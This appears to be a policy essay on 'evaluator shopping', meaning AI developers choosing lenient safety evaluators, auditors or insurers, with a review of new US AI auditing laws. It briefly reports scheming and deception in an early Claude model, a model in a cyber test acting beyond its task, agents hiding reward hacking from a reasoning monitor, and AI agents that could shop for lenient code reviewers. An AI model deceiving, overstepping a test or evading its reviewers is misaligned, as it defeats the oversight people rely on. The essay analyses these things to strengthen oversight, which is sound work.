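METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. METR says it is funded by donations, including money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but those companies give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

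METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. METR also occasionally tests other companies' models after release without the companies' help. But nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model kept on its own computers unless the company agrees, and most of a developer's power to choose its evaluator comes from this control over access.

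In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, along with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Accenture's independence is the hardest to establish because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

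Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people who use or train them. In May 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived unusually often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version of the model.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, are both publicly funded, so neither loses income if a developer stops working with it. The US body signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Both mostly depend on developers' consent to test a model before its release.

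The British institute has published at least one very unwelcome finding. On 4 August 2026 it reported on a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The finding was awkward for the institute too, since it had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. But the incident would have been hard to keep quiet because it affected outsiders, so it is weaker evidence of how the institute would handle a bad result that only it and the developer knew about.

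### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but disagreed widely about the reasons for it, and the difference matters because limited capability will stop being reassuring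 within the next few models, while better safeguards would keep working as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read the August report would therefore have formed too favorable a view, with no way of knowing it.

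Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer and had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR published an unflattering verdict. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to its conclusions.

That is real evidence against the suspicion that an evaluator chosen by the developer must be lenient, but a veto can affect a review even if no one uses it. A reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may soften a sentence before sending the draft. Nothing suggests that METR did so here, though a review softened in this way would include the same statement that nothing had been redacted.

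METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

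### What the public gets to see

METR's terms have varied a good deal within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What companies could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and other private information | Withdraw silently or redact private information, but not veto the public report |
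| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Redact private information, though METR could say that it had |

The right to withdraw from the pilot is the closest these arrangements come to rating shopping. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that a company could leave at any point before approving any of its private information for publication. A company could therefore apparently have read its own report and then left without the public finding out, much as a bond seller can look at a shadow rating and drop the agency. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't know whether another company left.

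The November assessment gave METR much better access, but the public saw little of what METR learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

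METR's access revealed one discrepancy. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

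Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, expects it to be much harder for companies "to get away with engaging overly-friendly evaluators" if readers can follow an evaluator's reasoning. This is a good argument, and by that standard the November assessment was a step backwards, because readers could check less even though METR had seen more.

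### A leaderboard where developers could hide bad scores

The closest measured case of selective disclosure in AI is private testing on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, people see two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Developers benefit from a high rank because they advertise it.

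*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. In one of the researchers' trials, two identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart, so a developer could gain a little by entering the same model twice.

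The study also found that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data from the Arena and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7 percent combined. Large developers can use this data to train models to please Arena voters, which gives them a second advantage. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticized, but they had supporting data, and developers have an incentive to hide bad scores regardless of who points it out.

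LMArena replied that the study contained errors and that its rules on private testing were public. It argued that a developer is not treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more versions. It also said that scores keep changing as people vote on the released model, which would gradually remove any advantage due to luck.

The last point is a good one about luck, as long as people vote on the same model that the developer releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place rank of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public, which later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected, and tightened its rules. The reply about fairness between developers is irrelevant to people who use the leaderboard to choose a model, since they are misled whether or not every developer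 had the same chance to mislead them.

LMArena still allows private testing. It has also become a company, raised $100 million in May 2025, and later that year began selling evaluations to developers. In 2024 it had little to gain from any particular developer's business, but some of the firms it ranks are now its customers, which gives it an incentive to cater to them. This incentive isn't evidence that it has changed a score for anyone.

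The leaderboard differs from an evaluation by METR or Apollo because developers were choosing which results to publish, rather than choosing between lenient and strict judges. The same voters judged every version, but honest judging does not prevent selective publication.

### Do the conditions for shopping hold?

Unlike a bank, an AI developer can usually switch overseers without anyone's approval, and it can approach a different evaluator for each model or kind of risk. Because much of this testing is voluntary, it can also choose to have no evaluator.

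Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is clearly right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But that doesn't mean METR is no check at all. It has published criticisms that Anthropic presumably didn't want, and after its May review it expected Anthropic to revise the report under review.

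The shortage of good evaluators limits how much AI developers can shop around. Few organizations know how to test the most advanced models, and a new evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems and earn enough trust to be given its secrets. A developer that replaced METR with an unknown firm would also have to explain the change. These practical obstacles will shrink if more firms enter the business.

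It is much less clear whether evaluators differ in leniency. Different bank examiners often judge the same banks, and different rating agencies the same bonds, but AI evaluators mostly answer different questions: Apollo looks for deception, SecureBio for biological dangers and METR for loss of control. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies in its pilot. A developer could test for differences in leniency directly by giving two evaluators the same internal risk report and publishing both verdicts, as long as neither evaluator saw the other's verdict first.

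Even if a developer found a more lenient evaluator, it would gain less than a bank would. A bad review from METR has no automatic effect as large as that of a CAMELS rating of 3. It may worry customers, employees or politicians, but Anthropic could keep its models in service after METR called its evidence inadequate. The incentive to shop would grow if governments or insurers rewarded good reviews, just as US life insurers bought more private ratings once a better grade reduced their capital requirements by more.

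Developers also can't choose which law applies to them as easily as a bank can by choosing its charter, though they may be able to choose their evaluator under a given law. A bank that takes a South Dakota charter gets South Dakota's supervisor. An AI developer that moves its headquarters to South Dakota must still follow California's rules if it offers its models to Californians, because state AI laws generally apply wherever a company does business.

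Catering requires the overseer to gain something from being chosen. METR gains no fees, and it was not short of money in August 2026, when it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it needs access from developers. METR acknowledged that in its pilot it offered companies a silent exit and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because its work relies on strong relationships with them. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

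Any careful writer leaves out weak claims, and METR stands by its conclusions. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because an evaluator with a legal right to the evidence would not have to make that concession. Even a government agency can depend too much on others for access, as the FDIC did at Washington Mutual.

Personal ties could have a similar effect. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Applying the same rule strictly to AI would be hard, because the people who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them have often worked, studied or lived with the people who build them.

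### Have developers dropped strict evaluators?

METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute have all reported unwelcome findings about Anthropic's models, and Anthropic kept working with all three. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months after advising against the release of an early version of Opus 4. The AI Security Institute published a further report on the Mythos 5 incident in October 2026, alongside Anthropic's own analysis. METR, whose May review was critical, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release and got employee-like access in October.

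OpenAI has kept working with METR too. In August METR published an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and in September METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about it. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

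No developer in these relationships dropped an evaluator for being strict, and Anthropic gave METR greater access after METR's criticism. This is encouraging, but it covers only two developers, both of which have publicly promised to take outside evaluation seriously and would look bad if they dismissed a well-known critic.

A developer could also shop less visibly, by letting an agreement lapse, giving a strict evaluator less time with the next model, or never inviting it at all. None of these would normally leave a public record. If AI evaluators listed the models they had started to examine, much as European rules require rating agencies to do for structured products, outsiders could at least see when a verdict was missing.

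## Would the new AI auditing laws and bills prevent evaluator shopping?

Most of the new laws and bills would leave AI developers free to choose their own evaluators. California's two new laws do little to prevent evaluator shopping. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would make it much harder for a developer to hide a bad verdict, but the developer could still pick the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

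Meanwhile, developers are about to choose auditors under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have told the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until January to set control standards, so they will apparently choose their auditors before settling them.

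### A market for private regulators

Most of these bills are based on the "regulatory market", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to bring them about. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The bills usually call the private regulators independent verification organizations (IVOs).

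Supporters think that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say private regulators could keep up with the technology, and competition would push them to find better and cheaper tests. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

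The obvious objection is that private regulators would compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would oversee these regulators and revoke the licence of any whose clients did not achieve the required outcomes. The regulators could then compete only over how to reach those outcomes. Scott similarly argues that bank agencies won't relax their safety standards much because they would be blamed for failures, but a private regulator would lose its business as well as its reputation.

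The answer works only if the government can tell fairly soon that a regulator is failing. It can tell with factory smoke, because someone can measure the smoke again. It is much harder to tell when the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, because a strict regulator and a lenient one could both have clean records for years. Tests of the models themselves aren't a dependable substitute either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

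The government would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes expertise that supporters say it lacks. This is a real problem, but it doesn't make the approach unworkable, because checking a sample of a few firms' work is easier than writing detailed rules for a whole industry. The checkers could also be outside experts, as they were in Gujarat.

The risk of shopping also depends on whether the law requires developers to use these regulators. If certification is voluntary, a certificate is useful only when customers, insurers or courts trust it, so certificates from a firm known for leniency are of little use. If the law requires a certificate from any licensed firm, all the certificates satisfy the law equally, and a lenient firm becomes attractive. Shopping can still happen when certification is voluntary, because the people relying on a certificate may not notice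 that it is too generous, as many buyers of mortgage securities did not.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), and doesn't require any developer to hire one.

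A developer that does hire an IVO may pay it "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of catering, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. The hope of repeat business was probably the main reason New York's garages were lenient, even though the state fixed the price of a test.

The law also gives developers only a modest reward for being audited. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive. Read literally, the law gives a developer credit for being audited even if the developer did poorly.

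Certification would have benefited developers much more under earlier versions. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, just as US life insurers sought more private ratings once a better rating saved them more capital. Dropping it probably did more to discourage shopping than any of the law's independence rules.

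Another change to the bill probably made shopping easier. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed in July would have had a new state commission publish standards for auditors to apply. Common standards would have narrowed the differences in leniency that make shopping worthwhile. Under the signed law, each IVO instead proposes its own benchmarks and methods, which the agency considers when deciding whether to designate it. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in who qualifies to assess it.

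IVOs must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to tell the state what they found at any particular developer. A developer could therefore get assessments from two IVOs and publish only the more favorable assessment. In a lawsuit, the other side could ask for the less favorable one, but only if it suspected it existed.

AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether companies comply with California's AI laws. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require either of them to send it to the state.

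The law has detailed rules on independence:

- An auditor can't check a system that it helped to design or run.
- It can't assign anyone who had a responsible job in the area under audit at the client within the previous 12 months.
- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the client until they have finished.
- The auditor can't have a financial or business relationship that would be likely to impair its judgment, but a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.

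An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Its removal may not matter much, because US states whose bank examiners often moved into finance were stricter, though that was a rough test. The last rule on the list matters more, because AB 1405 treats the client's fee as normal, and that fee is the main source of the conflict of interest in credit ratings and in Gujarat's old audit system.

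Some of the law's other provisions would help expose a lenient auditor. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Accounting firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them.

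Together, the two laws resemble Gujarat's old system, which also had qualified auditors who could lose their certificates for false reports. The California laws have better rules on conflicts of interest, but they also let the client choose and pay the auditor, and neither provides for anyone to routinely repeat an auditor's work.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut passed a broad AI law in the spring of 2026 that includes a multiyear trial of IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five, and a certificate from one would help a company in court but not shield it completely. AI Frontiers also says developers would typically choose and pay their certifier under this model.

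The reward in court gives companies some reason to shop, and the limit of five doesn't prevent it. In New York, a garage's first nearby rival had the largest effect on its pass rate, so five certifiers would give a company most of the choice it needs. But a small group would be easier for the state to watch, and the trial could produce useful evidence if several IVOs assessed the same systems and the state compared the results. Virginia has also asked a state commission to study the model.

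### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require two kinds of outside review.

The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass an honest audit.

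The second applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months and would cover models that the developer used only internally.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO |
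|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have one? | No | Not under this law | Yes, every year | Yes, if it is very large |
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but not by result | Normally the developer | The developer, but not by result | Presumably the developer, with no rule yet on pay by result |
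| Who approves the evaluator? | A state agency designates it | A state agency registers it | Nobody | The Commerce Department licenses it |
| Who sees the report? | Whoever the developer shows it to | The developer | The developer first, then the public in redacted form | The government and the developer at once, then the public in redacted form |
| What does a lenient evaluator risk? | Its designation | Its registration and a referral to the attorney general | Its reputation | Its licence |

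The IVO would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which is an improvement on the shadow ratings that bond sellers can quietly discard. If a developer dismissed a strict IVO, the federal government would still have the bad report, and the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State and federal officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any redaction they thought excessive.

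The rule has a gap, because the bill doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer before submitting it. These discussions help catch factual errors, but a developer could also use them to negotiate over the verdict before there is an official report to send to anyone.

The bill would also give an IVO a legal right of access to a developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. METR currently depends on companies' goodwill for such access and has accepted some awkward terms to get it. An IVO would still depend on the developer for its contract, but once hired it would not have to negotiate access. It would also have to report any important limits on what it saw.

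Most usefully, the government could order a new assessment at any time, including one to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The developer would have to obtain it, or the government could tell a licensed IVO to produce a report. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't set a number of repeats, require a different IVO to do them or specify who would pick that IVO. A repeat would be a much weaker check if the developer picked the IVO or if the same IVO checked its own work.

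The bill would bar developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result. Oddly, the section on IVOs contains no such ban, even though an IVO's judgment is more important and more subjective. The Commerce Department could add one in the conflict-of-interest rules it would write within 180 days. The department would also have to find that every IVO was independent of the AI industry, which is a strange requirement for a firm that might get all its income from AI developers.

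The section on IVOs doesn't restrict switching either. A bank under a serious enforcement order generally can't change its charter, but a developer could replace its IVO in the middle of a dispute. The Commerce Department would find out, because the developer must name its IVO in each response to an assessment. A rule that required the developer to explain the change and let the old IVO comment would add very little burden.

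### What would a lenient IVO have to fear?

Fathom, defending the bill, argues that it would set one public standard and let licensed IVOs compete to find better ways to test for it. The government could revoke an IVO's licence when its work, in Fathom's words, "does not hold up in the field". King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also likes the flexibility and calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI.

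The public standard, however, leaves IVOs plenty of room to be lenient. The bill's test is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An IVO that expects a model to bring enormous benefits can honestly accept a larger risk than one that expects smaller benefits. Neither would be breaking any rule, and a developer would naturally prefer the more optimistic IVO.

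Each IVO would also propose its own tests. The Commerce Department would have to find them adequate, but tests that met this minimum could still differ a lot in strictness. Bond sellers once took a group of deals mainly to S&P because its model for them was more generous, and developers could likewise choose the IVO with the most lenient tests, without anyone acting dishonestly.

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. Officials could reach that conclusion from new evidence, without a disaster, but they would have to look for the evidence. To see how much that matters, suppose an IVO would lose a client worth $5 million in future profit if it wrote an honest report, and that its licence is worth $100 million.

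| How leniency comes to light | Chance of losing the licence | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a disaster | 1% | $1 million | Yes |
| Occasional repeat assessments | 4% | $4 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Frequent repeat assessments | 10% | $10 million | No |

The threat of losing a licence is therefore weak by itself, but could be strong if the government paid for frequent checks. The calculation assumes that officials would carry out the threat. If only two or three IVOs could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would leave some developers without an evaluator, so officials might well only issue a warning.

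The problem is worse because only a handful of companies are likely to be large enough to need an IVO. An IVO could easily depend on one developer for a larger share of its income than New York's banking department once got from a single bank.

An IVO can, however, keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives an IVO a good reason to write problems down, but it might also encourage long lists of criticisms alongside a favorable overall verdict, which is roughly what the OTS produced at Washington Mutual. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the IVO to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to stop using the model.

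An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses involving a model it had assessed, unless a plaintiff could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity would cover even deliberate misconduct if it damaged only property. The section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers, but none for IVOs.

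Some immunity is sensible, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than any evaluator is worth, and few organizations would take the work if one honest mistake could ruin them. But immunity that also covers carelessness leaves little besides the licence to keep IVOs strict.

The bill does provide a way to spot problems in the market. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they have enough capacity and what threatens their independence. Comparing how strict the IVOs are could also help a good deal, but the bill doesn't require the office to do that.

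### The revised bill and its competitors

Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The largest change since the first draft concerns state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed restricting state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so a favorable report from a lenient federal IVO would not excuse a developer from a stricter state's requirements. That limits what a developer could gain by shopping, but it doesn't change who picks the IVO.

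The lack of binding standards also matters for shopping, because the less the government specifies, the more the verdict depends on the auditor. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set enforceable standards and to require independent audits. They didn't specify in their letter who should choose or pay the auditors. Even when audits are mandatory and formally independent, clients can still choose the firm they expect to be most lenient, as they did in Gujarat.

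Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an unfavorable assessment could delay a product that had cost billions of dollars. If developers choose their own IVOs under that bill, they would have a much stronger reason to shop than under the FRONTIER Act, where a bad report doesn't automatically keep a model off the market.

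The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. This would prevent evaluator shopping because developers could not choose their evaluators. But the usual disadvantages of a single overseer would apply, and government evaluators could become too friendly with a company, as the OTS apparently did with some thrifts. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

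### Would insurers be stricter?

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished, argues that the IVO model has a design flaw, because evaluators that developers select and pay have a financial reason to go easy on them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to check carefully and to charge more for dangerous practices.

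The essay appeared before SB 813 passed and says the bill had failed. It criticizes the version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, so its argument applies less to California's law as signed. The criticism of the FRONTIER Act as introduced still holds, since developers would pick their IVOs, which would bear almost none of the losses from a catastrophe.

US bank supervision offers some evidence for the insurance idea. Having its own insurance fund at stake probably made the FDIC more cautious than the OTS about Washington Mutual, but only late, and the FDIC achieved little without a right to see the loan files. Washington Mutual also couldn't replace the FDIC with another insurer, whereas an AI developer could choose among private ones.

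A developer could therefore shop for insurance as well. It would look for the lowest premium and the fewest conditions, and the insurer that offered them might be the one that had most underestimated the risk. A car insurer that underestimates risk soon loses money and raises its prices, so shopping for car insurance does little harm. Losses are much slower to correct the pricing of rare catastrophes. If each developer had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, an insurer that covered ten developers would expect about one claim a century, so it could charge too little for decades before finding out.

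Insurers also don't pay for all the harm, because policies have limits. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and a new safeguard would halve that chance.

| Limit on the policy | Insurer's expected payout per year | What the insurer saves from the safeguard | What everyone together saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | $25 million |
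| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

With a $1 billion limit, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand a safeguard that cost $2 million a year, even though the safeguard would be worth far more than that to the public. A higher limit would help, but few insurers could pay $50 billion. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe also has less reason to care how large it is.

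Regulators could require insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims, but this creates another opening for leniency. An insurer could hold less capital against AI policies it judged to be low-risk, so it might welcome a flattering assessment of the developer. Inflated bond ratings have already let US life insurers hold less capital.

Insurance should work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. Insurers could pay these claims in full, and would see enough of them to learn which developers were careless. They might also learn something about the risk of larger accidents. For catastrophes, mandatory insurance would probably be a useful addition to outside evaluation but is unlikely to be a good replacement. There is no direct evidence yet on whether AI developers would shop for lenient insurers.

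### Assignment and a common fund

The remedy with the best evidence behind it is to assign evaluators, pay them from a central pool and have someone else repeat part of their work. None of the laws and bills that use private evaluators clearly adopts it, but the FRONTIER Act could do so with fairly small changes. It already requires large developers to pay fees to the Commerce Department to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could add the cost of assessments to those fees and let the department choose which licensed IVO assesses each developer.

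A common fund would do less if developers still chose their own IVOs. Suppose five developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund, which then gave $20 million to whichever IVO each of them chose. No developer could bargain over price or hold back a payment, but an IVO would still lose $20 million when a developer went elsewhere. The fund would, however, help with price competition between IVOs, which could push fees below the cost of a proper assessment, as it apparently did for auditors in Gujarat.

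Assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. IVOs may specialize in different risks, and each would need time to learn a company's systems, so the department could not just draw names every year. It could assign an IVO with the right skills for perhaps three years, and let the developer object to a particular firm for a stated reason. Companies would also worry about giving their most valuable secrets to an evaluator they hadn't picked. The FRONTIER Act already lets them impose reasonable security rules on their IVO, and those rules could also apply to an assigned one.

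If Congress wants to let developers keep choosing their IVOs, more repeat assessments would probably be the most useful change. The department could pick a second IVO to redo a random part of each developer's assessment before that IVO sees the first one's report. Over a few years, this would show which IVOs were consistently more lenient than others, which nobody can currently measure for AI evaluators. It would not show whether the stricter IVOs were right, and it would miss any mistake that all the IVOs made.

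## What if an AI system can choose who checks its work?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to run a software project. The agent writes code and sends each change to a second AI model, which approves or rejects it. If the agent can pick the second model, or resubmit a rejected change until some reviewer approves it, it has much the same choice as a bank that can change its charter.

Many software teams already use AI reviewers because agents write code faster than people can check it. Some automated research systems also use a built-in reviewer to decide which of their results to keep. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that this reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the system it reviews.

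### Shopping without meaning to

An agent that picks a reviewer because it expects a lenient verdict is shopping in the same sense as a bank that picks a regulator for leniency. But an agent could also end up with a lenient reviewer unintentionally. If it tries a new reviewer after each rejection and stops at the first approval, that approval will more often come from a lenient reviewer than a strict one. If a developer rewards the agent for approved work, training could also reinforce the choice of lenient reviewers, even when the agent never reasons about leniency.

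There seems to be no published case of an agent deliberately choosing a lenient reviewer. The closest is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who gave two agents about a week each to write a research paper and told them to get feedback from several AI reviewers. One reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This looks more like poor judgment than shopping, because the agents had not picked the reviewers and they also reported that their own reviews had come out as "Weak Reject".

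There is better evidence that training can teach a model to satisfy a check without behaving better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for passing a monitor that read their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. They couldn't choose their monitor, so we can only infer that training would also steer agents towards lenient reviewers.

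### Do model reviewers differ in leniency?

AI reviewers can differ a lot, even when one company makes them all. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 code changes at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They classed 55 of the changes as wrong, nearly all because the code passed a benchmark's original tests but failed stronger ones. The table gives the share of wrong changes each reviewer accepted and the average cost of a review.

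| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% ($0.002) | 64% ($0.004) | 51% ($0.008) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% ($0.023) | 60% ($0.027) | 49% ($0.047) |
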